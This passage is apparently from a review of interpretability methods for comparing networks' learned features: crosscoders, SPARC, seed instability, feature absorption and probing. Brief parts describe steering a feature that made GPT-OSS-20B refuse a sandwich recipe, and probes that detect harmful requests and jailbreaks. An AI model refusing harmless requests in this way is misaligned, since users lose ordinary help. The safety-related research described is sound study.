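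Many of the chat-only features were easy to interpret, including some that responded to harmful requests, false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. But over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as its features did. The method also cannot show whether fine-tuning created a feature or only changed when an existing one activates.

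### Reserving features for each network

BatchTopK corrects the labels but not the preference for shared features, because a feature that helps both networks still makes better use of the limited number of active features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* addresses this with a dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary in advance into features for A only, features for B only and shared features. It rebuilds A from the A-only and shared features, and B from the B-only and shared ones. An A-only feature has no direction in B, so B's error doesn't affect it.

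In the artificial data, 2.5 per cent of the 2,048 concepts were exclusive to each network. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of them than the standard one, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It also usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts in an exclusive section or features that matched no concept.

The researchers then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, using a dictionary of 131,072 features and reserving 5 per cent as exclusive to a single model. They trained it on 100 million pairs of aligned tokens. In Qwen's section they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, along with narrower ones for official positions on Taiwan and Hong Kong. In Llama's section they found one for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, they found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright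 grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

They checked the main features in several ways:

- **Transfer to the other model.** They trained a linear map between the models' activations, used it to carry a feature's direction across and strengthened the feature in both models. Another language model rated how similar the effects were. All the features named above received the maximum score for exclusivity.
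- **Effect on answers.** They varied the strength of the party-alignment and American exceptionalism features over 30 prompts each. The answers changed strongly in the feature's own model and hardly at all in the other.
- **Other countries.** On prompts about other countries, strengthening either feature still made the model write about China or the United States, so the features do not represent propaganda or national pride in general.
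- **Repeated training.** The party-alignment feature appeared with all three random seeds. American exceptionalism and the narrower Chinese features appeared in two of the three.

The steering results are strong evidence that the features influence their own models. The evidence that the features are exclusive to those models is weaker, because an inaccurate map may be why a transfer failed. Training a map to minimise average error does little to make it accurate for rare features. The paper limits its claim to representations. Llama may have learned what party alignment is without having a matching direction for it.

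Most of the features in the exclusive sections did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers found the ones they report by searching automatically generated descriptions for potentially concerning topics, so human concepts guided the search even though they played no part in training. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features, so the copyright feature is a better example of an unexpected finding.

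### Making every network use the same features

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) strengthens the assumption that networks share features. It uses DINO and CLIP's image and text encoders, with the images' captions as input to the text encoder. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues ran the universal SAE themselves, only 45 per cent of its features were ever active for all three encoders. Most of the others were active for only one or two, which makes it hard to say what the encoders have in common.

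SPARC selects the same active features for all the networks. Each network's encoder computes a strength for every feature. SPARC adds these strengths across networks, selects the k features with the highest totals and sets the rest to zero in every network. Each network keeps its own strengths for the selected features. Training also requires each network's feature strengths to reconstruct the other networks' activations.

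As a result, 84 per cent of features were active for all three networks, 16 per cent were never active and none were active for only some. To test whether a feature meant the same thing everywhere, the researchers took the 50 test images that activated it most in each network and counted the labels that people had given them. If a label c occurs a_c times in one network's images and b_c times in another's, the similarity is

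J = Σ min(a_c, b_c) / Σ max(a_c, b_c).

| Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Joint selection and cross-reconstruction | 0.80 |
| Joint selection only | 0.73 |
| Cross-reconstruction only | 0.26 |
| Universal SAE | 0.22 |

Joint selection accounts for most of the improvement, but it makes a high score easier to get. If the networks jointly select a feature on only 50 images, those images will be the top 50 for every network that gives them a positive strength, whatever each network represents. The universal SAE used as a baseline for comparison may also have been poorly tuned, since in this run it explained only 11 per cent of DINO's variance, far below the 77 per cent that Thasarathan and colleagues reported for DINOv2 alongside other networks.

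With joint selection, the dictionary reconstructed CLIP's text activations less accurately, and R² fell from 0.87 to 0.73. But the method lets researchers use one network's code to query another. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used text to locate objects in pictures through DINO, which was never trained on text. The overlap with the correct regions was 0.143, close to the 0.157 they got by comparing CLIP's own image and text activations.

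### One shared dictionary and several private ones

All the methods so far keep a separate set of directions for each network. Zhu and Luo object that such networks share only the numbering of the features. They first use a fixed random projection to bring every network's activations to the same width, then pass them all through the same encoder. A gate gⱼ between 0 and 1 divides each feature between a shared dictionary and a private dictionary for each network:

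Xᵢ′ ≈ (Zᵢ ⊙ g)D_shared + (Zᵢ ⊙ (1 − g))Dᵢ,

where Xᵢ′ is network i's projected activations and ⊙ multiplies each feature's strength by its gate value. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, both in total and from the shared dictionary alone. It also rewards networks for activating the same shared features on the same input, and pushes each gate towards 0 or 1.

On ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the shared and private dictionaries together reached an R² of 0.60, the shared dictionary alone 0.54, and the private ones alone 0.11. Zhu and Luo compare the 0.54 with scores of 0.20 for the universal SAE and 0.41 for SPARC, but those scores measure how well one network's code reconstructs another network's representations. The 0.54 is for an easier task, reconstructing each network's representations from its own code. It would also include the contribution of any feature in the shared dictionary that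 only one network used.

A better test is whether the shared part of one network's representation can be used to find the same image in another's. In a version with four networks and 5,000 images, the top match was correct 3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent by chance. This is good evidence that the networks share some content, but they are far from having a common representation. The features in DINOv2's private dictionary mostly responded to geometric structure and spatial patterns, much like the DINOv2-only features found earlier with the universal SAE.

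### How much sharing to assume

These methods make networks easier to compare by giving the networks a common list of features. But each method also limits how differences between the networks can appear.

| Method | How a feature specific to one network appears | What limits such features |
|---|---|---|
| Universal SAE | It fires for one network only | The code must help rebuild every network |
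| Crosscoder | Its direction is near zero in the other network | Shared features reduce more of the error |
| Dedicated feature crosscoder | It is in that network's section | The size of the section |
| SPARC | Its strength is zero in the other networks | All networks select the same features |
| Gated-bottleneck dictionary | The gate sends it to the private dictionaries | The weights in the training objective |

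Researchers cannot use reconstruction accuracy alone to decide how much sharing to assume between networks. The standard and dedicated crosscoders for Llama and Qwen both explained 81.7 per cent of the variance, although only the dedicated one reserved features for each model. Zhu and Luo found that giving more weight to reconstruction from the shared dictionary made it worse at retrieving images across networks, and they know of no principled way to set the gate's weight.

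As with CKA, the result also depends on the inputs. For example, one network might represent only an object's colour and another only whether it is an animal or a vehicle. If every animal in the training data is red and every vehicle is blue, a joint dictionary could use the same two features to reconstruct both networks' activations, and the features would look perfectly shared.

Researchers can test the assumption by shuffling the second network's inputs, as in the calibration of CKA, and training the dictionary again. Any features that still look shared must come from the method. Researchers can also vary the number of reserved features. In Qwen, the party-alignment feature appeared whether they reserved 1, 3 or 5 per cent of the dictionary, while some of the narrower political features appeared only at 5 per cent. The party-alignment feature is therefore less likely to result from the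 number of features reserved.

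## Whether learned features are the networks' own

Researchers use learned features because a fixed vocabulary of concepts can impose its own organisation on a comparison. This reasoning assumes that extraction reveals structure a network already has. If it does, two dictionaries trained on the same activations should contain much the same features, even if their encoders, random seeds or sizes differ.

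Accurate reconstruction does not establish that learned features are the networks' own. A dictionary of kinds and colours and a dictionary with one feature per input can both rebuild network A's activations exactly, so choosing between them requires something other than the activations.

### What an encoder is able to find

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that the encoder makes part of this decision before training starts. An SAE's encoder multiplies an activation vector x by a weight matrix, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function. In the oldest common design, this function is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Feature i then fires wherever

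wᵢ · x + bᵢ > 0.

This region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU, a later design, adds a threshold that moves the boundary without bending it. A TopK feature fires only where its value is among the K largest, so its region also depends on the other features. If the constants are zero, doubling x doubles every value and doesn't change which K are largest. The regions are then wedges that spread out from the origin, so TopK separates concepts by their angle.

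Suppose network A also receives a picture of a grey rock and places it at (0, 0). The rock lies halfway between the red animal and the blue vehicle, and also between the blue animal and the red vehicle. A ReLU feature fires on a half-space, and any half-space that contains the rock also contains at least one input from each pair. A feature that fires for the rock therefore fires for at least two other inputs, so at most a third of its firings are correct. Its F1 score, which combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of rocks it detects, cannot exceed 0.5. The rock is still easy to identify by its distance from the origin.

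Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters of points in two dimensions, some of which no straight line could separate from the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 of 1 on a separable cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK did only moderately well on both. They also designed SpaDE, an SAE whose features fire according to the distance between x and a learned prototype, and it scored 1 on both clusters.

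In a second experiment, the researchers varied the number of dimensions a concept occupies. They made five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other designs could use more features on higher-dimensional clusters, and passed 80 per cent at nearly all settings. TopK's limit could mislead a comparison of networks. If one network represents a concept in 6 dimensions and another in 30, a TopK SAE with K = 16 might recover the concept well in the first and poorly in the second.

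SpaDE also had the most specific features on real activations, both from small transformers trained on an artificial grammar and from DINOv2 on pictures from ten classes. These results are harder to interpret because the researchers scored the features against parts of speech and image classes. A feature that perfectly matches the class "gas pump" fits a human category, but DINOv2 might group the pictures differently. The artificial clusters are better evidence because their true structure is known. SpaDE is also built on its own assumption that distance separates concepts, and in the first experiment it split one cluster in two.

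Researchers should therefore use the same type of SAE on both networks. Even then, the two dictionaries may miss the same kinds of concept and make the networks look more alike than they are. Repeating the comparison with a different encoder would help reveal this.

### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

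The researchers matched the features one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Letting features share a partner barely changed the result, so the one-to-one rule does not explain the low overlap.

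Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would fire. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.1 and responded to characters inside longer words. Training SAEs with more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

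These percentages depend on the settings, so researchers cannot assume a single rate of recurrence for every network. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries on GPT-2 found that over 90 per cent of features recurred.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found similar instability in vision models. They define the stability of two dictionaries as the average cosine similarity between their features after the best one-to-one matching. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, stability was about 0.5 across four seeds. Changing 5 or 10 per cent of the data had a similar effect. Fel and colleagues suggest, as a rough interpretation, that half of the concepts recur and half are new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every feature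 were at 60 degrees to its match, so we can't infer from it how many features recur.

Their solution is to restrict where feature directions can lie. In an archetypal SAE, the dictionary is

D = WX,

where each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. Every feature direction is then a weighted average of real activation vectors and cannot point somewhere the data never goes. A relaxed version allows small departures from this rule. Fel and colleagues report that their method is about as stable as older forms of dictionary learning, without the loss of reconstruction accuracy that those methods involve.

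This makes the features more repeatable, which is necessary for any comparison, but it does not show that they belong to the network. In network A, the "animal" direction (2, 0) is the average of the red animal and the blue animal, and the "red" direction (0, 1) is the average of the two red inputs. A dictionary of kinds and colours therefore satisfies the rule, but so does a dictionary with one feature per input. Principal component analysis is even more repeatable, because it returns the same directions on every run, but that alone does not make those directions units that the network uses.

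### Whether a larger dictionary would settle it

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether these differences would disappear if the dictionary had room for every feature. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they compared SAEs of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured whether its reconstructions improved. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary usually did improve them. The SAE with 1,536 features had 657 of these, including one for the phrase "make sure". On inputs that activated this feature, error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs for the smaller SAE but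 only 0.29 higher for the larger one, so the smaller dictionary had evidently left something out.

Other features in the larger SAEs overlapped with existing ones, and some resembled several at once. This suggests that a larger dictionary sometimes combines features instead of finding smaller parts. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two for a blue square. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. In network A, both possible dictionaries have four features, but the one with a feature for each input needs only one active at a time instead of two. Training that rewards sparsity will therefore select it, even if the network computes kind and colour separately.

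The researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features to see whether those features break down further. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

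The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found do not fully reconstruct the features. It also relies on its own sparsity assumption, and a network might use the Einstein direction as a single unit even though researchers can approximate it by combining other directions. The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that features in large dictionaries are not atomic.

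### Splitting and absorption

Features often split as dictionaries grow. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature seems to survive. Chanin and colleagues studied it in 2024, using features for the first letter of a word. Suppose that a language model represents the word "short" as

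x = s + t,

where s is the direction for words that start with S and t is specific to "short". If the dictionary contains s and t separately, it needs two active features to rebuild x. If it replaces t with the combined direction s + t, it needs only one. The "starts with S" feature can then stay off for "short" while continuing to fire for "sun" and "small". Reconstruction is just as accurate and the code is sparser, so training favours the version with a gap.

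The network itself has no such gap, since a linear probe can still find direction s in the activations for "short". But anyone who reads the learned feature as "starts with S" will conclude that the network treats "short" as an exception.

Such gaps can greatly weaken a match. Suppose ten S-words are equally common, and two dictionaries each absorb four of them, with no overlap. Each "starts with S" feature then fires on six words, and the two features share only two words. If each feature always fires with the same strength, their correlation, without subtracting the means, is only 0.33, even if both networks represent the letter identically.

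*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) measured how the gaps change with dictionary size, using SAEs trained on a Gemini embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector. The table shows how often the feature for the prefix "a" fired on text with each longer prefix.

| Number of features | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
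| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of these cases. The largest dictionary had both these specific features and a general one that fired on nearly everything it should. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest one, which suggests that too strict a limit caused the dip.

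### Building levels into the dictionary

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption by training several nested levels at once. In one version, the first features in the dictionary must rebuild the activations on their own, then a longer list that includes them must do the same, and so on. If a list contains "starts with S" but not "short", the "starts with S" feature has to fire on the word "short" to keep the error low. Another version nests the number of active features instead of the size of the dictionary.

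Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested both versions and four other SAEs on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4. They started by asking what a good hierarchy requires. If "tennis" is the parent of "tennis racket" and "tennis serve", then:

- each feature should correspond to something people can understand;
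- a child should be more specific than its parent;
- the children of one parent should resemble each other;
- the parent should fire whenever a child fires;
- the parent should usually be at least as strong as the child;
- when the parent fires, at least one child should usually fire too;
- the parent should get stronger as its children do.

Most SAEs do not come with a hierarchy, so the researchers built one from how often each feature fired when another did. They used 500,000 images to build the hierarchies and another 500,000 to test them. These are the results for CLIP:

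| Type of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Parents with their children | Features at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested numbers of active features | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE, with a hierarchy fixed in advance | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

Ordinary TopK features already formed sensible groups, with children that were more specific than their parents. But the features' strengths were inconsistent, and parents seldom fired together with their children. The Matryoshka SAEs did better on this, but a strong child still often went with a weak parent, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. The H-SAE met some of the requirements by design, but its children were generally no more specific than their parents, so a fixed structure does not guarantee that its features have the right meanings.

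Some of the hierarchies would be hard to find with a human taxonomy. In one, a general feature for "pool" covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training on images with text, since the word "pool" connects all three. WordNet would probably place swimming pools and billiard tables far apart, so finding this grouping is an advantage of learning the features.

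The depth of the hierarchy, however, depends heavily on the SAE. The two Matryoshka designs received the same CLIP representations, but one produced 1,147 features at depth 3 or more and the other produced 2. If researchers used a different design on each of two networks, they could report a large difference in hierarchy where none exists. The concern about fixed vocabularies applies here too, except that the levels come from the SAE's training objective instead of a list of words.

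### Concepts that are not single directions

An SAE represents each feature as one direction, but some concepts vary continuously or form a cycle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied such concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. Days of the week lay on a ring and colours on a curved surface, shapes called manifolds. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to that of the "Thursday" examples, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

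Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. An SAE's feature strengths cannot be negative, so it needs at least three directions to rebuild every point, and three directions 120 degrees apart are enough. A second SAE could use three directions halfway between the first three. Both would rebuild the circle perfectly, but each feature in one SAE would be at least 60 degrees from every feature in the other. Their cosine similarity would be at most 0.5, so no features would match at a threshold of 0.7.

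Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of features covers the whole shape, as in the example. In shattering, each feature covers one region, so there might be a separate feature for each day. In dilution, many features overlap, and no small group of them covers the whole shape.

The first test used artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. As the number of active features increased, TopK SAEs went from shattering to capture and then to dilution. Capture was best with about four active features.

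They then trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama. For each manifold, they added features one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how much of the variance the group explained. On average, the explained variance levelled off only after the group had many more features than the manifold had dimensions, which indicates dilution. On the manifold of years, most of the SAEs learned some features for the final digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

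This could account for some of the instability between seeds, since different sets of features can cover the same manifold equally well. Paulo and Belrose's more general explanation is that an SAE's training objective has many local optima, and different starting points lead to different ones. Both explanations may be right.

If a concept is spread over several features, researchers need to compare groups. In the example of the circle, the three features of either SAE span the same plane, so comparing the planes would give a perfect match. Finding the groups is harder. Bhalla and colleagues record whether each feature is on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1), then fit a model in which the probability of a pattern is proportional to

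exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall, and Jᵢⱼ for how strongly features i and j attract or exclude each other. A large value of either sign suggests that they belong together, since features for Monday and Tuesday may cover the same ring but never fire at once.

The method recovered the groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. In a small test on nine known features, these couplings clearly separated colours, days and temperature, whereas cosine similarity between decoder directions did not. But Bhalla and colleagues consider grouping features afterwards a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

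### The same-network baseline

A difference between the features of two networks is evidence that the networks differ only if it is larger than the difference between two dictionaries trained on the same network. Suppose 40 per cent of the features match between networks A and B. If only 42 per cent match between two dictionaries trained on A, nearly all of the difference between A and B could come from the extraction. If 90 per cent match between dictionaries trained on the same network, for both A and B, then the 40 per cent match is good evidence that the networks differ.

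To measure this, researchers can train three dictionaries on each network with different seeds. This gives three comparisons within A, three within B and nine between A and B. The SAE type, size, number of active features and amount of training should be the same throughout, since each affects the overlap. The matching rule should also be the same. For example, a comparison based on correlated activations cannot use the 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose measured with cosines as its baseline.

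The seeds also have to actually differ. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They think this probably explains why another group found that features matched well between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

Few of the comparisons described so far include such a baseline. Thasarathan and colleagues found little overlap between their universal features and those of a separate SAE for DINOv2, but the instability Fel and colleagues measured on DINOv2 suggests that many features might have failed to match even without joint training. The two studies used different SAEs and measures, so they do not show how many. RSVC is better protected against this problem because it also tests how well each network predicts its own features. Retraining the dedicated feature crosscoder with new seeds served a similar purpose.

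The baseline shows how much the results vary by chance, but it does not detect a bias that affects every dictionary in the same way. For example, ReLU SAEs might miss the same inseparable concept in both networks on every run, and a joint dictionary might favour shared features with every seed.

### Useful features and atomic features

Many researchers accept that learned features are not unique and use them anyway. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing one that suits the task. Usefulness is a reasonable defence for some purposes. If strengthening a feature makes a model refuse harmless requests, the experiment remains valid even if another SAE has no such feature. But the number of features that two networks share depends on how the dictionaries divide the activations,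 so using that number to compare networks needs a stronger justification.

Peng and colleagues argue that there may be a unique set of atomic features, and that SAEs recover more of it as they grow. They assume that X = ZD holds exactly, with no negative strengths, at most K active features per input, and directions that do not interfere too much. They prove that if every combination of K features occurs with enough variation in strength, no other dictionary can rebuild X with fewer active features per input. A dictionary with fewer features in total would need at least 2K active ones on some inputs.

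The condition about combinations is hard to meet. The four-input example does not meet it, because no input is both an animal and a vehicle, and every red input is equally red. This is why a dictionary with one feature per input can do so well. If animals came in many shades of red, a single "red animal" direction could not reconstruct them all, and separate features for kind and colour would do better. Many concepts in real data also exclude each other, as the days of the week often do. Peng and colleagues extend part of the theory to hierarchies in which a child feature never fires without its parent, but this does not cover every case.

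In practice, nobody knows how many features there are, and a dictionary is probably too small to hold them all. The researchers therefore also prove that a well-trained dictionary with room for m features approximately recovers atomic feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, C is a constant, and T(m) is the sum of these shares for every feature beyond the m most common. Common features should therefore recur between dictionaries while rarer ones vary. This would reconcile the theory with the results of Paulo and Belrose, who found that the features that fired most often tended to recur across seeds, although there were exceptions.

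The theory makes three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on the Gemini embedding model and one based on Llama, called Nemotron:

- **Features in small dictionaries should persist in larger ones.** About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match at every larger size up to 131,072.
- **Dictionaries trained on different texts should share features.** Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components.
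- **Large dictionaries should contain both general and specific features.** For prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best in one of the two largest dictionaries, as with the prefix "a".

These results count against the view that larger SAEs only divide features more finely, but they are weaker evidence that the features are atomic. Every SAE in the study used TopK, so some of the agreement may come from the encoder. A larger dictionary also has up to 32 times as many candidates to match each feature from a small one, so a 70 per cent match is easier to reach than between dictionaries of the same size. The researchers tested only the final vectors of embedding models and suggest that others examine the internal activations of language models.

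Peng and colleagues also disagree with Bhalla and colleagues about what manifolds imply. They argue that ordinary one-dimensional features can produce a curved shape if their strengths vary together, and they show that small sets of features recover such shapes for dates and colours. On this view, a ring of days is compatible with atomic features. But in the circle example, several sets of directions may produce the same ring, so reconstruction alone does not identify the atomic ones.

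If the theory is right, two networks might build their representations from the same atomic features but assign them different directions. When Peng and colleagues compared the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, only about 11,000 of the 131,072 features (8 per cent) matched at a correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 matched at 0.5. Without the same comparison between two Gemini dictionaries of that size, we cannot tell how much of the mismatch comes from differences between the networks.

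Until then, researchers could compare only features that recur across seeds and dictionary sizes within each network. This would remove many artifacts of the extraction method, but also many rare features, including some that only one of the networks has.

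## Known concepts, unknown concepts and the naming of features

A dictionary that changes with the random seed may still be useful, depending on what researchers want from it. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the theory of atomic features, distinguishes between tasks in which the concept is an input and tasks in which it is an output. The concept is an input when someone asks whether a text mentions dogs, and an output when they ask what makes people click on a headline. An output concept counts as "unknown" because nobody could name it beforehand, even if it turns out to be something as familiar as surprise.

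Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are often a poor choice for known concepts but a powerful tool for discovering unknown ones.

### Tests on known concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and passed the activations at each text's last token through a public SAE. They then trained probes on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared these probes with five standard methods trained directly on the activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network.

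Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task using validation data and only then measured its test score. Trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test data would have exaggerated their value. With plenty of balanced data, this validation procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score.

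They expected SAEs to help more when the data were poor, since a probe that uses a few clean features should be less likely to fit noise. But SAE probes did not improve results on average when training examples were scarce, when one class was much rarer than the other or when some labels were wrong. They also did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data, for instance in language, partly because they relied on irrelevant features. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for living rooms raised the probe's AUROC on the altered sentences by 0.024.

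Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering as well as detection. They took 500 concepts for each task from the automatic labels of public SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. For each concept, the training data contained 72 responses that expressed it and 72 that did not. In the steering test, a language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three,

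3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

so a response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and any zero makes the total zero.

Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, methods that compute a direction from labelled examples did best, including one that subtracts the average activation of one group of examples from that of the other. SAEs were not competitive on either test.

AxBench tests the labels as well as the features, because steering with a badly labelled feature will produce the wrong concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that if a supervised procedure selects and labels the features, SAEs come close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. This suggests that poor selection and labelling caused much of the SAEs' failure on AxBench. But the procedure uses supervision, which SAEs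 were supposed to make unnecessary.

Peng and colleagues attribute the detection results to an SAE's reconstruction losing some of the information in the activations. SAE probes could still do better on some tasks because the encoder is nonlinear. In the four-input example, no linear probe on network A can separate the red animal and the blue vehicle from the other two inputs, but a linear probe on a dictionary with one feature per input can. Such cases seem to have been too rare among the 113 tasks to improve the average result.

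### Whether probing is a fair test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used probes to detect whether a user's request was harmful. The test data included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Linear probes on the activations classified even these almost perfectly. Probes on five or more SAE features were nearly as good on familiar data but generalised worse, although the team had predicted they would generalise better. Because of this and other negative results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

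Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even a perfect dictionary, he argued, might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. A member of the team replied that the size of the gap still mattered because it implied that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. This would mean that either harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or the SAEs were poor.

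Another participant in the same discussion developed the first possibility. Suppose the model has its own concept, "schmarmful", that is close but not identical to the benchmark's definition of harmful. An SAE that found "schmarmful" would score lower on the benchmark than a probe trained on its labels, even though the SAE described the model correctly. A fairer test would compare how well each predicts the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

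This is a good defence of SAEs as descriptions of a network, but it does not make them better detectors of concepts that people have defined. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct, because a poor SAE could produce the same gap as an accurate SAE for a model with different concepts.

Marks also describes a case in which researchers know a concept but have no data that isolate it, which does not fit neatly into either of Peng and colleagues' categories. For example, it may be hard to collect data that distinguish a model giving the answer it believes from one giving the answer it thinks a person believes. Marks and others had used SAE features, but no gender labels, to stop a classifier from relying on gender. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well, so this task was easier than he had thought.

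### Successes in discovery

Peng and colleagues' main example of discovery is a method for generating hypotheses about text. It trains an SAE on text embeddings, selects the features that best predict an outcome such as engagement with a headline, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as topic models or prompting a language model, and human raters rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

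In another example, researchers studied how a language model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were active, which suggested that it had planned the ending. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. It helped that the dictionary had a specific feature for "rabbit", since a feature for animals in general would have been much less informative.

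Unreliable features can still be useful for discovery because researchers can check the result without using those features. For example, once researchers suspect that a topic attracts clicks, they can label the headlines directly and ignore the SAE. In detection or steering, however, any error in the feature affects the result.

The evidence that SAEs help discover unknown concepts is narrower than the evidence that they do poorly on known ones. The headline study compared SAEs with other methods, but Peng and colleagues mention no such comparison for the rhyming example. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, one contributor doubted whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's activations. Peng and colleagues do not claim that SAEs can never do well on known concepts.

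### Two questions about two networks

When researchers want to know whether two networks both represent a known concept, the results above suggest training a probe for that concept on each network rather than looking for a matching SAE feature in each. A feature could be missing simply because one SAE split or absorbed the concept.

Finding out what differs between the networks requires a method that can propose a concept, such as RSVC or a crosscoder. Researchers can then test the proposed concept as they would a known one. For example, RSVC found a feature in ResNet-50 for hands lifting a barbell that was hard to predict from ViT-S. Researchers could label new pictures by whether someone is lifting the bar, then train probes on several layers of ViT-S. If the probes succeed, both networks represent the action, and the original difference was in how or where they represent it.

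The second step should use new data because a search through many features will find some differences by chance. If researchers test 131,072 features at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 6,550 will appear to differ even if none do.

Researchers can also compare two models' outputs instead of their activations. Peng and colleagues describe work that used SAE features of the outputs to compare two versions of the language model OLMo 2. The 13-billion-parameter version was better than the 7-billion-parameter one at using archaic spellings in historical texts. This method avoids having to align two activation spaces, but it compares the models' behaviour, not their internal representations.

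### How features get their names

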